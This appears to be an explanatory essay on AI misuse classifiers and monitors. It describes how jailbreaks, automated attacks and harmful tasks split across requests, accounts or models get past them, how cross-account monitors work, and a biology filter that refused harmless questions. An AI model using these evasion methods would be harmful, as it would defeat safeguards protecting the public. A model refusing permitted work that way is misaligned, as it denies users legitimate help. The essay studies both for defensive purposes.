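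The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system depends on the definition. A universal jailbreak is usually defined as a strategy that works on most of the questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight. Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight with half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found four such attacks against the older pair of classifiers and one against the exchange classifier. The four took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates, and the one took 100 hours.

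No participant in the bounty programme found such an attack on the cascade either. An apparently earlier abstract of the paper called a system with the same 5.4-fold saving "production-grade". However, Cunningham and colleagues concede in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result had not predicted what experts could do. The paper reports no equivalent expert attack on the final system, whose 1,736 hours of testing came through the bounty.

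The researchers also warn that software faults can create openings as effective as any jailbreak. Anthropic has since had a large fault of this kind. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 contractors. Better classifiers would not have caught anything in those contractors' conversations.

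### Tests since January 2026

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British government institutes each tested several iterations of its earlier classifiers before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The most important outside result came in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers. The attack took about 660,000 queries, and the jailbreak scored an average of 68% on unseen biological-misuse questions. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

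UK AISI does not say which version of the classifiers it attacked, so the result may not apply to the final system. Its accounts were also exempt from the bans that so many flagged queries would normally trigger. Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. OpenAI's request classifier for GPT-5 also failed the test, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have developed specific countermeasures. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

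The result shows a weakness in measuring robustness by vulnerabilities per thousand queries. One universal jailbreak in 660,000 queries is a rate of 0.0015 per thousand, less than a third of the final system's rate, so the classifiers that UK AISI broke would rank as the most robust. The number of queries is a reasonable proxy for effort when people write them, but a poor one when software does.

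In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the same kind of attack against the latest deployed exchange classifier for biology, using three Claude models and 25 harmful prompts. The classifier failed to block between 92% and 100% of the exchanges, depending on the model. It blocked nearly all exchanges from most of the other jailbreaks they tried, so it remains an obstacle to less sophisticated attackers. Because this classifier read the request and the answer together, its failure against this attack can't be due to the information gap that Cunningham and colleagues set out to close.

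The study also weakens a reassuring finding from the January paper, that attackers who got past the older pair of classifiers got worse answers. Two such attacks had cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were already wary of relying on this because the two attacks differed so much. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. With the automated attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. Scores still tend to fall more on tasks that require more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, the average loss from a subset of the jailbreaks was 40%.

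Bounty results now look like a lower bound on what a capable attacker could find. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that UK AISI is much better than Anthropic's other channels at finding new jailbreaks. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared its own automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers since April. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

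## Harm spread across requests that each look harmless

Even an exchange classifier has no access to requests the same person made last week, from a second account, or to another company's model. Sometimes requests are harmful only in combination. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of the recruitment process. Their requests for help with a cover letter could be identical to an honest applicant's.

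Computer intruders have also used this method. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that each task looked like a small, ordinary piece of defensive work, and that Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

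### Two experiments from 2024

The first measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that rarely does, to produce working programs with deliberate security flaws. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and had the flaw.

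Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the capable models, never succeeded alone. The table shows success rates in percent, and the middle column gives the rate for the better of two single-model methods.

| Weaker model | Alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 31.3 |

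The paper's headline figure, the jump to 43%, is the largest of the five gains. With Mixtral the gain was only 6 points. The questions were synthetic, and no security expert checked the programs. Still, the requests to Opus never mentioned a flaw, so even a perfect classifier on Opus would have had nothing to flag.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied a single well-guarded model and measured how much an attacker could learn from answers that were each acceptable. They took multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry and let the attacker's own, smaller model consult the guarded one. If the smaller model gives the right option a probability of $p_0$ before the consultation and $p_1$ afterwards, the leak is

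$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to 81% is a leak of about 0.95. The leak on the biology questions also averaged about 0.95 when the attacker used Mistral 7B and split them up, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. On chemistry, the difference between the two methods with the same attacking model was small enough to be chance.

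Llama Guard 3 screened both the requests and the answers. The researchers chose questions that the guard flagged when they were asked directly, but when Mistral split those questions up, the guard raised only 0.34 flags per attack. An attack usually took six interactions, so the guard flagged roughly 6% of them. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the attacker, the guard raised 0.03 flags per attack, though less information leaked.

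Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits this leakage must make the model less useful. In their example, a system returns a blank more often the more an answer could reveal in the worst case. A student who asks the same question as an attacker is just as likely to get a blank.

### A limit that does not depend on the classifier's size

A short argument shows why a larger classifier can't solve this problem by reading the same single exchange. Let $P$ be the distribution of an attacker's exchanges and $Q$ the distribution of harmless ones. A classifier flags some set $A$ of all possible exchanges, so its detection rate is $D = P(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $F = Q(A)$. Therefore

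$$D - F = P(A) - Q(A) \le \max_{B}\,\big[P(B) - Q(B)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the largest difference between the two distributions on any set of exchanges $B$, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. If the attacker's exchanges look exactly like everyone else's, the difference is zero, and a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 0.1% of them. If the difference is 5 percentage points, the best possible classifier with the same false-positive rate catches 5.1%.

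Real requests usually fall between those extremes, and a better classifier can get closer to the limit. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this with 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them, and 50.6% when an attacker split them up. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. (Guessing would get about a quarter right, so splitting gained the attacker nearer 25 points than 50.)

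The researchers then tested whether Llama Guard 3 could distinguish pieces of these questions from pieces of similar questions that models answer freely. Its AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the attack data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively. The pieces therefore contained some signs of their origin, many of which the original guard had missed. A larger guard might detect more of them, but the pieces looked more harmless as their number grew, which lowers the limit on how well a classifier of any size can perform.

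### A proof about filters that compute less than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different, computational limit that applies even to a single request. For any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

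The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The classic version starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large primes:

$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know $p$ and $q$ has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent is 1,024, which reduces to 4 modulo 60. The maker can therefore compute the answer as $2^4 = 16$ without doing ten squarings.

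In the proof, the puzzle's answer is the key to a hidden harmful request. The model runs long enough to find the key, but a filter that has to finish much sooner can't find it. Without the key, the prompt looks like any other.

Three assumptions limit what this means for real classifiers. The first is that the filter runs much faster than the model. A filter with as much computation as the model could also solve the puzzle, so the main theorem does not rule out a larger filter. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter this powerful would itself need to be aligned, and that its owner might as well use it in place of the untrusted model. Running such a filter on every request would also be expensive.

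The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while in use. Probes read those internals, so the proof doesn't cover the probes that Google and Anthropic use. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires such access.

Finally, the proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but they point out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

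Other theorems in the paper cover much more powerful filters, but in narrower circumstances. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of time) can pick out the harmful prompts. Another theorem shows that even a filter with more computation than the model fails when the harmfulness of an answer is itself too hard to compute. That might be true of a business plan with obscure consequences, but it seems a poor description of weapons instructions, which an expert can usually recognise.

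The proof shows that a small filter can't be guaranteed to catch everything, but not how often real requests would get past one. It also doesn't rule out that a larger filter would catch most of what people send.

### Following a conversation, then an account

A monitor can recover some of the missing information by reading more than one exchange. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the easiest case, a task split up within one conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues later built an attack of this kind for computer security tasks. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught essentially all of these attacks at modest false-positive rates.

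Following an account over time is harder, but weak signs can add up. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is assembling something harmful, and that each of this user's requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a person as from an honest user. One request raises the odds to 1.5 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. If the requests are independent, thirty of them raise the odds to

$$\frac{1.5^{30}}{100{,}000} \approx 1.9,$$

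or nearly two to one that the user means harm.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. A monitor that covered only the latest requests failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones. The researchers therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a classifier together.

| AUROC | Single requests | User history |
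|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B, trained on such attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one on single requests but better once it had the history. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a larger classifier helps most here when it can see the history. Even with the history, heavy dilution increased false positives for every classifier tested.

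This defence also assumes that each person uses only one account. In the invented example, if a user spread the thirty requests evenly over ten accounts, the odds for each account would be only about 3.4 in 100,000. Banning suspicious accounts has the same weakness if it is easy to open new ones.

### Comparing one account with another

When Brown, Bhargav and colleagues spread their attack over separate accounts, the monitor that had caught nearly all of the single-conversation attacks caught only about 20%. They then built a monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive.

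An ordinary monitor first scores each conversation for suspiciousness. The system then converts the conversation into a list of numbers representing its subject matter, which it uses to group similar conversations from different users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

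The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic that contained 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
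| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Both monitors used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement came from comparing conversations, not from a bigger classifier. The gain is modest, and the error rates are much too high for a product, since even 1.47% is about fifteen times Anthropic's target.

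Real services also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures above don't clearly show this, because the false-positive rates differ between the two settings. Nobody has published a test at close to a realistic ratio.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to keep related requests out of the same group, and that ambiguous material stayed in the groups too long and caused false positives. The researchers changed the design in response. To their surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same attack under different accounts. The researchers still say a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

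### Keeping the data

A monitor can compare conversations only if they are stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that checking each interaction separately and discarding it immediately is not sufficient, because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. The company therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this rule overrode earlier agreements to keep no data. Anthropic does not train on the data, and it logs any human access.

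Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Many customers in regulated industries did find it hard to accept. A law firm's requests may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain employees can see.

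In response, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would let customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic plans to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention at all, presumably without the monitoring that retention was meant to allow.

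OpenAI has chosen a similar design. Its data documentation says that it keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and that approved customers can opt out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across the interactions of customers who opt out. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of a problem but never the text. Axios reports that the scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, whose data settings are unchanged.

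These designs let fewer people read the data, although software still has to read it. They may also weaken detection. Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's login, but much less when the customer is the attacker. Comparing accounts across customers may be harder if each customer holds its own records. An attacker can also wait out a 30-day limit. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so the best public measurements from 2026 are still those from simulated traffic.

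Storing more data would not have exposed the attack in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Claude received only ordinary programming requests. The harmful part of the work went to weaker open models, which anyone can run privately, so no company would have a record of it.

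## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Most of the gaps described so far let harmful requests through. The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 instead flagged harmless ones, a fault Anthropic accepted deliberately. The company released the model on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that flagged almost any question about biology, then narrowed it two months later. Most of the trouble came from this broad rule, which a larger classifier would also have enforced.

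### A broad filter for an early release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and Fable 5 to everyone. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. For the time being, these would include most requests about biology and chemistry.

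Earlier Claude models had a classifier that blocked a small set of weapons-related questions. Anthropic kept it but no longer thought it was enough, because the company was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and because its models had become much better at practical science.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the two models, contains some of the evidence. In one exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists and Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists produced better plans than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without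 it.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on new biological weapons, but that it did not replace the rare specialists such work requires. Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion about specialists than it had been with earlier models.

The company released Fable 5 with a classifier that put coverage ahead of precision, and said so at launch. It later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

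### What happened to a flagged request

Anthropic said in June that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes sessions on unrelated work such as accounting and web design, so it is a poor measure of how often the safeguards triggered for biologists. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier flagged all of them, they would add only two percentage points to the average.

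The fallback made each of these flags less disruptive to users. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, which is true for most school and health questions. The fallback also explains why the company tolerated so many flags, since a developer can accept more false positives when users still get a decent answer. Anthropic's January system, which refused requests outright, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts sessions and the other exchanges.

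Anthropic's apps switched to Opus automatically and showed the user a notice. Developers who used the company's main programming interface got a refusal with a stated reason by default. To get a fallback, they had to set one up themselves or opt in to Anthropic's.

Anthropic says it runs its narrow weapons classifiers on all its recent frontier models, which would include Opus 4.8. If a request for help with a weapon fell back to Opus 4.8, these older classifiers would therefore still check it, and any answer would come from a weaker model.

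### Caterpillars and mitochondria

The model went offline within days because of a US export-control order, and complaints about the filter spread when the model returned at the start of July. Users posted screenshots of flagged questions, some of which appear in NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). They had asked about caterpillar metamorphosis, mitochondria and the main unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice they received described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

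Screenshots on social media are poor evidence of how often something happens, but Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A flagged question about caterpillars was therefore to be expected.

These flags were correct under Anthropic's rule. The question about caterpillars is harmless, but it is plainly about biology. If a classifier is trained to flag biology in general, a larger one will learn to do so more reliably and may recognise biology in questions where a smaller one misses it. The classifier had learned the rule well enough, but the rule was too broad. Unlike the unclear rules discussed earlier, it was easy to apply consistently.

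### The revision of 7 August

Anthropic therefore rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised constitution and checked that it still "generally" flagged harmful content and dual-use research. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products.

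The revised filter was meant to let Fable 5 answer most everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then was to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

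The company gives two examples of why such work is hard to separate from misuse. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A detailed enough rule can separate a question about caterpillars from one about toxins, but separating a drug developer's question about toxins from a poisoner's is much harder. Anthropic chose to flag both kinds of toxin question.

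This choice affects the false-positive statistics, because Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the content is outside the rule's scope. When a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question goes to Opus 5, that counts as a correct flag, though the researcher would probably consider it an error.

Anthropic had used a similar fix on its overcautious 2025 prototype, adding many harmless categories to the constitution, but it made several other changes at the same time.

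### What an 85% drop can hide

The August announcement does not mention any change in the classifier's size, only that such classifiers are smaller than the model they protect. It also gives no detection rate for harmful or dual-use requests, either before or after the revision.

The drop in fallbacks is hard to interpret without a detection rate. Suppose the original classifier flagged 100 biology requests, 5 of which Anthropic still wants to flag. The invented figures below show two revisions that would each cut fallbacks by 85%.

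| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful or dual-use requests flagged | All fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Revision that keeps every correct flag | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Revision that loses two of them | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The second revision misses 40% of what the original caught, yet the headline figure is identical. When the requests that should be flagged are a small share of all flags, the total is almost entirely a count of false positives. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags such content, which is some reassurance, but "generally" could mean a detection rate of 99% or 80%.

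The 85% figure implies that, if the new classifier still caught everything the old one rightly caught, at least 85% of the original biology fallbacks in the test were on content that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

Anthropic says the classifier became better at recognising subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions, but outsiders also cannot tell how much better. An improvement is plausible, since the new examples were written to teach those differences, but raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run both versions of the classifier on the same harmful and harmless requests and publish the error rates.

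The announcement also doesn't say whether the classifier's size changed. If Anthropic retrained the same model, the case would be good evidence that new rules and examples can remove most of these flags without additional capacity. If it also moved to a larger model, the extra capacity might explain some of the improvement. The announcement attributes the improvement entirely to the constitution and the data, which suggests that Anthropic retrained the same model but doesn't rule out a larger one.

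### Why some false positives will remain

Anthropic illustrates its filter with a line that runs from clearly harmless biology on the left to clearly harmful biology on the right, with dual-use research just before the harmful end. The classifier flags everything to the right of a boundary, which Anthropic places some way to the left of dual-use research, so the filter also catches some requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic calls the gap between the boundary and dual-use research the safety margin. It narrowed the margin in August but did not remove it, which is why it says that some false positives will "inevitably remain".

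One reason for a margin is that people who want dangerous help can disguise a request as ordinary research, which moves it to the left on Anthropic's line. If the boundary lay exactly at the edge of dual-use content, even a light disguise would get a request past it.

A margin can also make sense when nobody is disguising anything, because the two kinds of error have such different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of answering a harmful one and $c$ the cost of sending a harmless one to a weaker model. Rerouting has the lower expected cost when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)c$, or

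$$p > \frac{c}{c+H}.$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $c$, the filter should reroute any request with more than a 1-in-10,001 chance of being harmful. If one in 5,000 questions of some type is harmful, the filter would reroute 4,999 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Even a classifier that estimated every probability perfectly would produce these false positives, because they follow from the ratio of $H$ to $c$.

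The formula also shows why the right margin changes between models. A more capable model raises $H$ and a better fallback model lowers $c$, and either change justifies a wider margin. In September, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5.1 because, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), it was better at cybersecurity tasks.

Nobody knows the true values of $H$ and $c$, and disagreements about Fable 5 are often about these values. A biologist who thinks the model adds little to what a weapons programme already has would choose a much smaller $H$ and a narrower margin.

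A larger classifier might still help with part of the margin. If it could detect that a question with an apparent risk of 1 in 5,000 really had a risk of 1 in a million, the filter could let that question through. Anthropic's larger chemistry classifiers made fewer mistakes on graduate-level questions in 2025. But a larger classifier can improve on a smaller one only where the text contains a clue that the smaller one missed.

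### Letting vetted scientists through

A vaccine developer and an attacker can send the same question, so the text sometimes gives no sign of which one is asking. It would then help to know where the person works, what they are studying and whether an institution vouches for them. A trusted access programme collects this information in advance. The AI developer vets applicants and applies looser safeguards to those it approves.

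At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards within weeks, but it took longer. *Claude accelerates protein design*, published once Opus 5 was available, still described life-science research tasks as blocked in Anthropic's most capable model and said the company would share more about an access programme soon. By 1 September, the system card for Fable 5.1 described a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which approved scientists can use the Mythos version.

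Approved scientists still have some safeguards, which Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. In June, it had planned to remove them completely. The 30-day data retention rule also applies to these scientists by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later release. Monitoring after approval matters because scientists are vetted only once, and their later requests may not match the project they described.

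Vetting also has weaknesses. An attacker can steal an approved scientist's login, and an approved scientist can have bad intentions. A company can also exempt the wrong people, as Anthropic did when it switched off its filters for roughly 50,000 contractors. And a programme for professionals does little for students or independent researchers who have nobody to vouch for them, so they still face the general filter.

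### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it said had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same day that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. Since the August figure was also 85% and the safeguards had not changed, Axios was probably describing the same cut, not a second one.

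In Anthropic's comparison on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but the benchmark isn't limited to biology, so the loss for biologists could be much larger. For protein design, Anthropic reported a score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2, which would make sense if Fable still can't do such work unaided.

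### The arguments over the broad filter

The fullest criticism of the filter is Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, written while the model was offline. The biologist argues that Anthropic made strong claims about biological danger without showing much public evidence of competence in biology, and that such claims invite harsh government regulation. The biologist adds that if every new model had Fable 5's launch safeguards, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework and, worse, would lose decades of faster progress towards new treatments.

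The August revision mostly resolved the complaint about health and coursework, but not the more serious one about research. A student loses little when Opus explains mitochondria instead, while a scientist working on a new drug may need exactly the abilities the filter blocks. Anthropic's own protein designers were using Mythos 5 and estimated that it sped up parts of their work about tenfold. The company has also built a laboratory and plans its own drug research, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, so it had an advantage over the scientists who were denied access. It also had a commercial reason to give them access, since they are potential customers.

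Outsiders can't easily check whether the danger justified the filter. Biological defence specialists from Deloitte tested Mythos 5, and outside experts graded some of the other exercises, but Anthropic made the overall judgement itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model's chemical and biological tests, objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent evaluation of these risks. An independent evaluation might find that the filter was unnecessary, or that the danger was greater than Anthropic thought.

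The filter also can't stop every attacker Anthropic considered. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model. A classifier can't defend against theft, but it does block the much easier route of getting those abilities through a subscription.

The best argument for Anthropic is that the realistic alternative in June was a later release for everyone, including the large majority of users who never ask about biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of flagged biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but still considered Fable 5 obviously the best model available. Anthropic said at the start that the filter was too strict and relaxed it within two months. The filter still lost the company some goodwill. Joseph Perla,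 who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

The broad filter's mistakes were also easy to see and to reverse. People post screenshots when a question about caterpillars goes to a weaker model, but not when the filter misses a dangerous request, so public complaints push a developer almost entirely towards a narrower filter. Without a published detection rate, neither critics nor defenders can tell whether the August revision narrowed the filter too far.

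## Testing whether a larger classifier would close a gap

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a larger classifier would have sorted Fable 5's biology questions more accurately. A developer can study a gap in its own classifier by training classifiers of several sizes on the same data, as Anthropic and FAR.AI did, and comparing how much harmful content each one misses at the same false-positive rate. An estimate made by extending the trend to larger sizes is much less certain than it looks.

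### An invented case

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains four classifiers, each four times as large as the one before, and tests them on the same 500 harmful items at the same false-positive rate.

| Relative size | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items missed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Each enlargement removes half as much as the one before it: 8 percentage points, then 4, then 2. If this pattern continues, the next enlargement removes 1 point, the one after that removes half a point, and all future enlargements together remove 2 points. The miss rate gets ever closer to 4% but never goes below it. The curve has the form

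$$m(s) = c + a\,s^{-b},$$

where $m(s)$ is the miss rate at relative size $s$. The floor $c$ is the miss rate that remains however large the classifier gets, $a$ is the part of the smallest classifier's miss rate that size can remove, and $b$ sets how fast it disappears. Here $c$ is 4%, $a$ is 16% and $b$ is 0.5, because each fourfold enlargement halves the second term and $4^{-0.5} = 1/2$.

A classifier of size 256 would cost roughly four times as much to run as the largest of these and would miss 5% of harmful items instead of 6%. If the curve is right, a larger classifier would still miss about 20 of the 30 remaining items, no matter how large it was.

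### Sampling error

Another 500 items would have given slightly different miss rates. For a miss rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

The largest classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%, so a further improvement of one point would be too small to detect. If the developer used a separate test set for each classifier, they would need more than 8,000 harmful items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 6% to 5%.

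Testing both classifiers on the same items helps because the comparison then depends only on the items where they differ. If the larger classifier catches five items that the smaller one missed, and misses none that the smaller one caught, chance would produce that result one time in 32. If it catches 15 new items but misses 10 that the smaller one caught, the net gain is still five, but chance would produce a gain at least that large about one time in five.

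Other errors add to this one. Many test sets contain rewordings of a few questions, and a classifier tends to catch or miss the rewordings of a question together. If the 500 items were ten versions each of 50 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions, they would carry as much information as about 91 independent items, and the margin would grow to nearly 5 points. The threshold is also uncertain, because at a 0.1% false-positive rate only ten of 10,000 harmless examples lie above it, and another sample could easily have had six or fourteen. Results also vary randomly between training runs, which is why Cunningham and colleagues averaged their low-cost classifiers' scores over three runs with the training data in different orders.

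### How far to trust the fitted floor

Sampling error affects the estimate of the floor more than it affects any single miss rate. In the invented case, these three curves all stay within 1.1 points of every measured rate, and sampling error alone would hide gaps that small.

| Relative size | Measured | No floor: $18.9\,s^{-0.29}$ | Floor of 4%: $4 + 16\,s^{-0.5}$ | Floor of 6%: $6 + 14.2\,s^{-0.7}$ |
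|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| 16 | 8% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 64 | 6% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| 256 | – | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 4,096 | – | 1.7% | 4.3% | 6.0% |

A developer who believed the first curve would keep enlarging the classifier, and one who believed the last would stop at once.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that measurement errors at the ends of the range distort an extrapolation most when the fit is a simple power law. The invented case is also most sensitive at the end of its range. If the largest classifier had missed 25 items instead of 30, the best-fitting floor would have been about 1.7%, and if it had missed 35, about 5.7%. A five-item change at size 16 would have moved the floor by only about 0.1 percentage points.

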